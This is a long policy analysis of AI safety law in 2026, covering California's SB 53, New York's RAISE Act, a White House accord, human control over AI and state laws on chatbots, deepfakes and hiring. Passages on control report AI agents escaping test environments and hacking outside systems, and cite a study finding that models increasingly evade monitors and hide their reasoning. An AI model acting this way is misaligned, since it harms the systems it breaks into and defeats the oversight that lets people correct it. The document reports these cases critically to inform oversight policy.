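An independent safety review could be a test of a model, an audit of the company that developed it, or an approval the company must obtain before releasing it.

A test measures what the model can do. If officials feared that a model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, an evaluator might ask it questions that normally require a specialist, try to persuade it to ignore its safeguards, and compare how well novices do with its help and with a search engine. A worrying result is fairly strong evidence of danger, but a reassuring one is weaker evidence of safety because the evaluator may have asked the wrong questions. A reassuring result also applies only to the version tested, so a developer that later gives the model new tools or more training needs a new test.

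An audit examines the developer's conduct. The auditor reads the developer's safety plan and checks whether staff ran the promised tests, who could copy the model's weights, and what managers did about bad results. This can catch a developer that ignores its own rules, but a developer that follows a weak plan can still pass.

Certification lets the reviewer block a model's release. The argument for it is that a company could otherwise release a model that failed a test or an audit, and companies have been reluctant to rule that out. At a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not promise to automatically hold back a model that failed an independent safety test, according to a Taiwanese news report by 張 (2026), *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*. The argument against it is that a certifier needs a passing standard, and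 nobody has agreed on one for most of the feared harms. Waiting for approval would also delay harmless models. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, credits California with leaving space for experimentation by relying on disclosure and incident reports instead of approval before release.

Stanciuc's account of the governors' request includes no veto for the reviewer. A bill that required only audits or only tests would satisfy the request, though audits and tests would catch different failures.

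### The laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of weights in the model times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training text. By this estimate, training a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁵, too few for the law to cover it.

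California's AI safety law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, its plan for managing catastrophic risks, and update it every year. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must also publish a report on the model's capabilities and intended uses. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that developers must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

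SB 53 does not clearly require the independent safety reviews the governors requested. Brookings lists independent assessments among the topics a developer's framework must cover, but a developer can meet that requirement by describing its approach to outside assessors. The Reason Foundation notes that a large developer must disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing risks, but a developer could apparently report that none did.

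New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but only the large ones must register with the state and publish a safety framework. A start-up that trained a model above the computing threshold before earning any revenue would therefore have to report incidents but would not have to publish a framework.

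New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Even the higher fine is only 0.6% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and far less for the largest developers. Developers may worry more about the lawsuits and bad publicity that follow a violation.

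The state has had to build its enforcement quickly. DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, will receive registrations and oversee incident reporting. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that the office got its first full-time employee in September. On 17 November, state Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the law, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

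Both laws define incidents more narrowly than the governors' request suggests. New York's definition of a critical safety incident, as Bot Mutiny describes it, includes theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, and California's has the same condition. If someone stole a frontier model's weights, the developer might not have to tell either state until somebody had used the stolen model to injure a person, when a warning would be much less useful.

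The injury condition also applies when a developer loses control of a model. California makes an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The exception would cover some escapes from test environments, but perhaps not one in which the model used an unsecured route without deceiving its developer. If the governors want breaches reported before anyone is hurt, they are asking for more than either state now requires.

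### The promises to the White House

Trump and technology executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September 2026. The accord is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the president's preferred term for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company sets up controls on its models during training and deployment, and an internal team makes sure those controls work. An external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls independently. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and sees that the company fixes any problems.

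The White House published the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December. The companies are to have minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027, so an auditor who starts on time may have no settled standard to audit against for the first month. The companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

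| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Signed September 2026, first deadlines on 31 December |
| Outside review | Large developers disclose how far outsiders took part | A state-backed centre is to help review safety frameworks | Each company hires an external auditor |
| Time allowed for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours | No duty to report to a public authority |
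| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | A committee of the company's board |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | None |

The voluntary accord goes further than SB 53 on outside review, and it took effect faster than a statute would have. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions open. The accord itself acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

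The accord's weakness is enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored security concerns its staff had raised months before one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Internal checks depend on executives wanting to hear bad news. A board committee offers some protection when they don't, but its members still answer to the company's shareholders.

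Advocacy groups had rejected reliance on promises before the signing. On 16 September, ARI (2026) and others wrote to Senate leaders that audits must be mandatory and independent, and that the government should set the standards. The demand for government standards matters as much as the demand for mandatory, independent audits, because an auditor who checks a company against its own standards can only report whether the company met them.

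### What the Carnegie study found

SB 53 also leaves much of the standard-setting to companies by design. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma". Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. Companies design their own risk management, since they have most of the expertise, and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies get some power to check their claims. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Newsom had convened.

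According to the study, the law is a critical first step but is incomplete. California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, because without them officials can collect a company's claims but have trouble verifying them. The state also needs to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, a finding consistent with the narrow definition of an incident. It does not yet have an adequate answer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over designing its successors.

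Open questions about carrying out the law also include which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. A vague framework is hard to enforce because an auditor cannot show that a company failed to take "appropriate" care. A very detailed one may be out of date before the yearly revision, and it reveals more about the company's defences to rivals and attackers.

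The study is mainly guidance for officials. It could hardly measure whether SB 53 had prevented any accidents, because the law had been in force for less than a year. Since the study was finished, one author has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but they illustrate the shortage of evaluators and how easily evaluators move between the companies and the bodies that check them.

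### California's recommendations of 18 November

Eight days after the study appeared, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out recommendations from a state agency that consulted four outside experts. Under them, the state would write baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during a model's training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incidents and prepare verified ways to shut down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

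Most of this would be new. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, although Illinois also requires audits. According to Spangler, Governor Kathy Hochul has said that New York could require an AI "kill switch", so the state may move in the same direction as California.

Newsom leaves office in January, so his recommendations depend on others to enact them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to act quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom also asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's plan or treat it as a minimum standard.

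The Council published its principles four days later, making the federal government responsible for the national risks of developing AI. California's cap on self-improvement fits that division worst. Work on a successor model is development by any definition, and the feared harm would reach far beyond the state, so the cap is a federal matter under both the stage test and the reach test. Mandatory testing during training is also a federal matter under the stage test, although a test need not change how a company trains its model.

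A shutdown order could fall under state or federal authority, depending on its reach. If California told a developer to stop offering a model to people in California, it would be regulating use within the state. If it ordered the company to switch the model off altogether, a hospital in Ohio that relied on the model would lose it too, and Ohioans would have had no vote on the order, though in an emergency they might benefit from it. The House's FRONTIER Act would give a similar power to the Secretary of Commerce, who acts for the whole country.

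California can fairly reply that the federal government has not done the job the governors assign to it. As long as there is no federal rule on self-improvement, a state rule takes no authority from Congress. Many of the leading developers also have offices in California, and a state has an ordinary interest in dangerous work inside its borders, whether at a refinery or a computer laboratory. These are good reasons for California to act before Congress does, but weaker reasons to keep a separate cap after Congress has set one.

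Timing may matter more to California than where the line between federal and state authority falls. If Becerra signs a law before Congress passes one, California can claim the protection that the Principles of Federalism give to existing stricter standards. A state that waited might have no existing standard to protect.

The recommendations are also in tension with the governors' principle about small companies, because baseline standards for all developers would apply to firms that SB 53 does not cover. It is unclear from California's summary of the plan whether small firms or models with limited abilities would get lighter standards.

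### Who evaluates, who pays and what they can see

The governors leave open who would choose the evaluator. Under the Joint Commitment, the company chooses. It can hire people who know its kind of model and start within weeks, but an evaluator who finds too many problems may not get the next contract. Two recent California laws could narrow the choice. One creates a registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, and the other sets up a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems. A company might still pick the most lenient evaluator on an approved list. Congress could prevent that by having an agency assign evaluators, but the agency might assign someone who lacks the right skills.

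New York is trying a public evaluator, a new centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in funding. It will evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review companies' frameworks. 張 reports that the state plans to bring together more than 80 researchers there. Such a centre has no clients to please, but it must compete for staff with companies that pay much more, and a legislature can cut its budget in a bad year.

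If developers pay evaluators directly, the companies that create the risk bear the cost, but the evaluators have a reason to be lenient. If the government pays, evaluators are more independent, but the public bears the cost. Congress could combine the two by charging developers a fee and letting an agency use it to hire evaluators. New York already charges developers for registration, according to 張, so such a fee would have some precedent. It would have to rise with a company's size to respect the governors' wish not to keep small firms out.

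How much any of these evaluators can learn depends on their access. Someone who can only type questions into a released product sees roughly what a customer sees. An evaluator with deeper access could examine a version without its safeguards, read training records, and interview staff. ARI and its fellow signatories want models examined before companies deploy them even internally, which would require access to unreleased models. Developers can object that each extra person with access to the weights could leak them. Having evaluators work on the company's premises and machines lowers that risk but lets the company watch their work. For a model that might help make a weapon, the deeper access seems worth these drawbacks.

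### Which models and incidents count, and who learns of them

If the threshold is set in computing operations, a company can calculate before training whether its model will cross it, but the threshold will catch fewer dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. A threshold based on abilities would match the danger more closely, but officials would have to test a model to find out whether the testing law applied to it. Congress could use computing power to decide which models get a short screening test, and use the results to decide which need a full review. That would cost more than a single threshold and leave companies less sure of their duties in advance.

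The main choice in defining an incident is whether to count near misses as well as actual harm. Near misses are more common and happen earlier, so reports of them would give the governors the credible evidence they want to match safeguards to. Aviation safety relies heavily on such reports. But if every odd action by an AI agent counts, an office with a handful of staff will receive thousands of reports and may overlook a serious one. A workable rule might cover any theft of a frontier model's weights and any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems, whether or not anyone was hurt. It could leave out failures that stayed inside the developer's own test environment.

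Reporting deadlines involve a similar trade-off. A company that must report within 24 hours may know only that something is wrong, and the engineers who should be fixing it will be helping lawyers fill in a form. A 15-day deadline allows a better report, but other companies with the same weakness may suffer the same attack before it is filed. A law can require a brief notice within about a day and a full report later.

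A single federal recipient would spare companies duplicate reports and could compare incidents from across the country. But if that agency lacked staff or had political reasons to keep quiet, no other agency would have the reports. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by allowing California to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least as strict and the state formally designates it. The state can thus stop duplicate reporting while keeping the power to resume it. This depends on there being a strict enough federal rule, and California officials would not automatically receive the reports developers send to a federal agency.

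States need to see at least some of the reports to do the work the governors reserve for them. If criminals use a stolen model to attack hospitals, Indiana's officials can warn hospitals there only if someone tells them about the threat. The argument against sharing is that a report may describe a weakness the company has not yet fixed, and 50 state offices are harder to secure than one federal office. Companies may also write less candidly for a large audience. New York has exempted its incident reports from public records requests, and California will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Congress could likewise give the full reports to designated state officials, under a duty of confidentiality, and a summary to the public. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive reports, but an emergency manager or a health department may need the warning sooner than a prosecutor.

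## "Humans must stay in control": what the phrase can mean

Officials can learn from safety reviews and incident reports what a model can do and what has gone wrong, but that information is of limited use unless somebody can act on it. Moore put this concern first when he summarised the governors' views in the National Governors Association's press release of 22 November: "We agree that humans must stay in control." Few politicians would disagree, partly because the phrase could refer to any of three different policies.

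### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase is Moore's. Human control is not among the six principles Stanciuc lists or in the passages Charles quotes, though it might appear in a minor sentence elsewhere in the document. The nearest equivalents are the requests for independent safety reviews and incident reports.

Moore said "we agree", but Braun's and Cox's published remarks are about other topics, so Moore's statements elsewhere are the best guide to what the phrase means.

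### Three kinds of control

In the most familiar kind of control, a person decides each case. A caseworker decides whether a family loses its benefits, a manager decides whom to hire, and a police officer decides whether to make an arrest, even if software advises them. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let software accuse people of fraud without human review, and the state later found that about 93% of those accusations were wrong.

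Control can also mean that people can correct or stop an advanced AI system. Suppose an agent that is testing software starts copying itself to a server outside the company. Its developer has control in this sense if staff notice in time, can cut the agent off, and can change the model so that it does not do this again.

The phrase can also mean that elected governments, rather than a few companies, set the direction of the technology. For example, a legislature could vote on whether AI should design its own successors, or the boards of four or five companies could decide privately.

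One kind of control does not guarantee another. A company might have perfect control of its model and use it in ways most voters oppose. A democratically elected legislature might vote to let software decide every benefits claim. A caseworker might decide every claim personally, with advice from a model that its developer could not reliably shut down.

| Kind of control | Requests by the governors that would serve it | What the requests leave out |
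|---|---|---|
| A person decides each case | State power over how organisations use AI | Any requirement that a person decide |
| People can correct or stop a system | Independent safety reviews, incident reports, federal responsibility for national risks | A power to order a shutdown |
| Elected government sets the direction | A federal framework, caution about preemption, rules that do not favour large companies | Any list of decisions that companies may not make alone |

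### What Moore seems to have in mind

Moore talked about control at length in an interview that Axios published three days after the principles came out (Curi, 2026, *Wes Moore links Washington's AI inaction to corruption and dark money*). He said voters hate AI because they fear losing control. He cited the Book of Genesis, in which God gives humanity dominion over the earth, and added that "dominion was given to humanity, not to robots". Asked whether regulation would let China win, he said the question was "man versus machine".

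That answer is awkward for the Council, which has "American AI Dominance" in its name and defends safety in its principles as a condition of winning the technological race. It also doesn't fit most of Moore's complaints, which are about people and would remain even if a robot obeyed its owner perfectly. He objected to the influence of "such a small group of companies" and to billionaires making decisions "in a quiet room by themselves". He also said that the people who are supposed to protect the public are profiting, and that members of Congress trade stocks while they discuss what protections to pass.

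His September framework for Maryland is broader. According to Curi, it is aimed partly at frontier developers, and one of its priorities is to hold companies responsible for releasing dangerous models. This would indirectly support the ability to stop a system, because a company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to hold a dangerous model back. *Protecting Marylanders in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Governor Wes Moore, 2026) summarizes the framework, which also promises protection from bias in individual decisions such as hiring. The framework would also give workers a voice in how AI is used. That is control by the people affected rather than by a supervisor or a legislature, and an employer could grant it without having anyone review the software's later decisions.

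Moore said in a September statement that Marylanders deserve guardrails for "their rights, privacy, and dignity" (Wood, 2026, *Moore proposes AI rules to protect Marylanders, wading into national debate*). The Office of Governor Wes Moore's *Governor Moore Outlines AI Framework to Protect Marylanders* (2026) presents the framework as a response to the lack of federal guardrails. The framework and the interview suggest that Moore is thinking mainly of elected government directing the technology, and to some extent of stopping dangerous models. He says least about who decides individual cases, although that is where a governor has the most power.

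### When a person approves whatever the software suggests

The preamble to Maryland's 2024 act on AI in state government addresses individual decisions (Maryland General Assembly, 2024). It says that those who design, develop and deploy automated systems should consider which actions need a human alternative. It also calls for notice that a system is in use, the name of whoever is responsible for it, and clear explanations of outcomes. A preamble states a law's purposes and does not normally create duties, so this one does not by itself give residents a right to a human decision.

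Suppose Maryland did create that right, and software then recommended rejecting 1,000 benefit claims, 50 of them wrongly. A caseworker who had to review 200 files in an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes for each. Approving the recommendation takes one click, while rejecting it means writing a justification and perhaps explaining the delay to a supervisor. The caseworker would probably approve nearly everything, so most of the 50 families would still lose their benefits, even though the state could truthfully say that a person had decided every case.

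Counting how often reviewers overrule the software would not show whether they were in control, because a low number may mean that the software is good or that nobody is reading the files. The agency could find out by adding some files with recommendations it knows to be wrong. If reviewers approved 18 of 20 such recommendations, they were catching about one error in ten and would probably catch only about five of the 50 wrongful rejections. The agency could also have reviewers write down their own decision before they see the software's.

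Such measures take time, and agencies usually buy the software to save time. People also make mistakes and have prejudices, which is a reasonable argument against requiring a person in every case. If software made fewer errors than tired caseworkers, residents might be better off with automatic approvals and a person reviewing every proposed rejection. Utah's prescribing pilot, in which physicians check closely at first and less later, rests on a similar idea. Control depends on the reviewer having the time, information and authority to reach a different answer from the software's, and on somebody checking whether this ever happens.

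The more basic decision is whether to use a system at all. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that too many state leaders accept claims about AI's benefits at face value and go straight to planning how to introduce it. By the time a caseworker reviews the first file, the agency has chosen the software, what it measures and how cautious it should be. The caseworker can correct individual errors but can seldom change those choices.

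Maryland's AI policy for state agencies covers AI agents, which make case-by-case review even harder. An agent that processes a claim might search several databases, write to an employer and update a record, in hundreds of small steps. Approving every step could take a person as much effort as processing the claim themselves. In practice, someone sets limits in advance and intervenes if the agent crosses them, so controlling individual decisions depends on being able to stop the system.

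### Whether people can still stop an advanced system

The evidence from late 2026 is not reassuring. According to Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026), OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had accessed websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commerce Department in the middle of the year. The company did not notice at first. The House bills would put that same department, Commerce, in charge of frontier developers.

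Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. These cases show that the companies failed to contain their agents, but not that anyone tried and failed to switch one off. Still, a company must notice an intrusion before it can stop it or file an incident report.

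Signs of trouble in AI models are getting harder to notice. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it, often with the help of other software, to catch problems. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models were more likely than older ones to get past a monitor that could see only their actions.

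The models in that experiment were following instructions and the barriers were deliberately weak, so the result is little evidence of how often a model would try to escape unprompted, but it is better evidence about the monitors. The institute concluded that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning, which matters for the governors' request for independent safety reviews. An evaluator who relies on reading a model's reasoning will learn less from each new generation of models. Under a law that required reviews but did not specify methods, reviewers could keep issuing clean reports while their reviews became less informative.

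The governors also ask only for information, even if a reviewer finds that a developer could not reliably shut down its model. California's proposed shutdown power and the emergency orders in the House's FRONTIER Act would give governments the power to act in such a case.

### The November dispute among AI leaders

On the day Moore's interview appeared, Axios also published *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026). It reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). The article also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, both spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

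Anthropic replied that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

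Amodei's distinction is useful. A self-driving car makes life-critical decisions every minute with no person approving them, but few people would say that its passengers had given up self-government, because legislators can still ban the car or change the rules it drives under. The difficult cases are tasks that are also acts of government, such as ranking prisoners for parole. If officials come to follow a program's rankings automatically, and later write the parole rules to suit the program, they will have handed over some of their authority without voting to do so.

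In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, published in Time, Marshall (2026) warns that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines. Moore would presumably agree, but Altman's and Wang's position would not satisfy him. "Keep humans in charge" does not specify which humans, and all the executives in this dispute are themselves humans in charge of companies, or parts of companies, whose influence he objects to.

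Moore's own position also has a difficulty, because Trump is an elected president and he chose voluntary commitments over regulation. To call that a loss of democratic control rather than just a bad choice, Moore has to argue that money distorted the decision, which is why the conflicts of interest he alleges matter so much to his case. Curi reports that Moore wants Congress to treat AI oversight as an "emergency" in the first 100 hours of Democratic control. If Congress did so and still voted for light regulation, the decision would be democratic even though Moore had argued against it.

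### What a state can enforce

States are best placed to enforce a requirement that people make the decisions in individual cases. A governor can order state agencies to have a person review every proposed rejection of benefits, and a legislature can require insurers, hospitals and employers in the state to do the same. Most of the federal proposals would leave such rules on the use of AI alone, although the White House framework would let a company challenge them as an undue burden. The hard part is making sure the review is genuine, which a state can do with its own inspectors.

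A state can do much less to stop an advanced system. It can require incident reports and can perhaps order a company to stop serving its residents, but it cannot shut down copies of a model running in other states. The Associated Press noted in October that states have limited power over a technology that spans the country and the globe. Congress could give a federal official authority over every developer in the United States, but even that official could not switch off a model running on servers abroad. The remaining risk calls for agreements with other governments, which is presumably one reason the governors want Washington to lead on international cooperation.

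Elected officials' control over the direction of AI is divided between the states and the federal government. Maryland can decide what its agencies buy, and this year Moore signed a law against deceptive AI in campaign advertising, which protects the elections this control depends on. But a national decision about whether to build ever more capable AI belongs to Congress, since Maryland's legislature answers only to Marylanders. Maryland also can't fix the conflict of interest that Moore complains of most, because only Congress can stop its members from trading shares in the companies they are supposed to regulate.

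## State protection of children, consumers and workers

The governors want to keep authority that rests mainly on the states' police power over health, safety and welfare, and most of that authority predates AI. By late 2025 all but 12 states had passed some kind of AI law, according to Government Technology's *On AI, States Generally Seek Innovation With Protection* (2025), which summarises a Council of State Governments survey. The four governors who lead the Council have a more modest record than one might expect from that figure, and some of the most ambitious state laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027.

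### The tools states already had

Every state has a statute against unfair or deceptive business practices, which its attorney general usually enforces. North Carolina has no AI statute for private businesses, but ungovr's *North Carolina*, a page from a tracker of state AI laws, explains that the general statute already covers companies that use AI deceptively or hide that a customer is talking to a bot. Such a statute applies to a new product from the day it goes on sale, but it works less well when nobody has lied. A chatbot that truthfully identifies itself as software and then encourages a child to hurt herself has deceived no one, so the attorney general would have to prove that the company acted unfairly. That charge is vaguer and gives companies little idea in advance of what to avoid.

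States also license professions and regulate employers through laws on discrimination, pay and layoffs. A state board can suspend the licence of a therapist who harms a patient, but chatbots are not licensed, so legislatures have instead regulated what companies claim about their products. Tennessee, for example, has prohibited AI from representing itself as a mental-health professional, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

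A state can also set conditions on the technology it buys. A tracker by the law firm Orrick lists an Indiana law, in effect since 1 July 2026, on technology contracts signed by state agencies and local governments. Congress is unlikely to limit this power, since both the White House framework and the House's FRONTIER Act would preserve it. Contract terms protect residents only where the government is the buyer, though a company may find it simpler to sell everyone the version the state demanded.

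### Chatbots and children

California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that it is time for a break. People injured by a violation can sue. Oregon and Washington have also passed laws to protect minors from chatbots, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups. New York's legislature passed a bill in June that would make operators check users' ages. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) describes that session as a shift from regulating developers to regulating how people use AI. The governors want states to concentrate on regulating use.

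Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require operators to estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from sexually explicit content and simulated emotional dependence, and have procedures for dealing with suicide and self-harm. The rule on emotional dependence addresses a harm that filters that check one reply at a time are likely to miss.

It is too early to know whether these laws prevent injuries. Reminders look like a weak remedy, because a thirteen-year-old can know she is talking to software and still depend on it. Colorado plans to collect evidence. Operators must send the attorney general a yearly report measuring how well their safeguards work, although the act does not explain what the report should contain, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The office is writing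 rules to specify the contents. If an operator reports that it referred 10,000 users to a crisis line, nobody can tell from that number how many it missed. Someone would have to read a random sample of conversations to find out, which creates a privacy problem.

Utah has no general law on companion chatbots, despite Cox's concern about minors. A 2026 bill would have required hourly reminders to minors and barred chatbots from producing content for them that promotes suicide, self-harm or sexual behaviour, according to News From The States' *White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance*. The bill passed the state House 68 to 1, but the Senate adjourned without passing it, according to ungovr. The White House blocked another Utah AI bill in the same session, as the title of the News From The States article indicates.

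Braun has also signed a law to protect children on social media. Platforms will need a parent's verifiable consent before an Indiana user under 16 can have an account, and they must restrict algorithmic recommendations, according to WIBC's *Indiana Governor Mike Braun Signs Bills to Protect Children Online*. The attorney general can enforce these rules, according to WRBI's *Gov. Signs Bills Protecting Kids Online*. The law covers one use of AI, recommendation systems, but it probably doesn't cover companion chatbots outside social media platforms.

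### Chatbots that offer therapy

Utah acted earlier on chatbots that offer mental-health support. Under a law that took effect on 7 May 2025, providers must tell users that they are talking to AI, may not sell their identifiable health information, and must label any advertising in the conversation, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The state's Division of Consumer Protection can fine providers up to $2,500 per violation.

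In the same session, Utah relaxed its general rules on disclosing AI. Gluck (2025), in *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*, explains that two bills narrowed the duties in the state's 2024 AI act. An ordinary business now has to disclose that it uses AI only when a customer clearly asks. Within about a year, Utah had tightened its rules where a mistake could do the most harm and loosened them elsewhere. This is close to what the governors mean by matching safeguards to risks and reviewing them regularly.

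Illinois has instead banned companies from offering therapy by AI since August 2025, and licensed therapists there may use AI only for supporting tasks such as paperwork. Residents of both states can still describe their troubles to a general-purpose chatbot, which may fall outside both laws. Comparing the two states would therefore reveal little about which approach leaves people better off, unless many people used the specialised products.

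### Deepfakes and personalised prices

All four of the Council's states have laws against deepfakes. North Carolina extended its criminal penalties to AI-made intimate images in 2024, according to Recording Law's *North Carolina AI Laws and Regulation (2026)*. According to ungovr, Indiana did the same that year and also required a disclaimer on AI-altered campaign material, while Maryland passed a law on intimate images in 2025 and one on impersonation in 2026. Legislators from different parties can agree on these laws fairly easily because the victim is obvious and the conduct resembles existing crimes.

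Police and prosecutors enforce most of these laws, but they have to find the offender first, which may be hard if the image came from an anonymous account abroad. Utah's 2026 law also applies to the companies that make the tools. It bars AI image generation services from distributing fake intimate images without the verified consent of the person shown, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Utah Governor Signs Nine AI Bills April 2026* (2026). Counting convictions would show that a state uses its law, but not how many people the law deterred.

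Maryland's Protection From Predatory Pricing Act, in force since 1 October 2026, restricts grocers' use of personal data to charge some shoppers more. For example, a grocer might use app data showing that a customer never compares prices to charge her $5.20 for cereal that costs everyone else $4.50. State regulators could seek up to $10,000 per violation, or $25,000 from a repeat violator, but the customer could not sue under the act, according to Morgan Lewis' *Maryland Enacts HB 895, Becoming First State to Restrict Personalized Pricing* (2026).

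The Office of the Governor of Maryland's *Governor Moore Signs Legislation to Protect Marylanders’ Pocketbooks in Grocery Stores* calls the act a cornerstone of Moore's commitment to protecting residents. But Consumer Reports, which tests products and lobbies for consumers, argued that the act was unlikely to protect anyone because changes backed by industry had left loopholes and weak enforcement. Discounts could create a loophole. If the law restricts only personalised increases, the shop can raise the cereal's price to $5.20 for everyone and send a 70-cent coupon to everyone but her.

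Two months is too short to judge the act, and later evidence may be hard to interpret. Greenberg Traurig's *Maryland Enacts Food Sector Personalized Pricing Law* says it is unclear how widely grocers had adopted such pricing. Without a measure of its use before October 2026, low use in 2027 could mean either that the act worked or that few grocers had been using it.

### Automated decisions in hiring and lending

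Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and has required them to tell workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring and promotion. The state's Department of Human Rights handles complaints. The National Association of Attorneys General reported in 2025 that most of the 20 states with comprehensive privacy laws let consumers opt out of high-risk automated decisions.

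New York City has the longest experience with a law on hiring software. Since 2023, the city has required employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias every year and to publish the results. For a 2024 study, researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so the researchers could not tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it. The study is useful evidence about compliance but does not show whether hiring in the city became fairer.

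On 14 May 2026 Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI law, which had never taken effect. The new law will mostly give people information and a chance to object when software influences an important decision about work, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education or public services. The 2024 law would have required companies to guard against discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the new duties.

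Suppose a warehouse in Denver uses software to rank job applicants, and on 4 January 2027 it rejects a man because the software's data wrongly show that his forklift certificate has expired. The warehouse must already have given clear notice that it uses such software, and by 3 February it must explain in plain language what part the software played. The man can then have the date corrected and ask for meaningful human review of the decision. He could not demand a correction if the software had marked him down for his manner in a video interview, because the right covers factual errors and excludes opinions, predictions and scores, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*.

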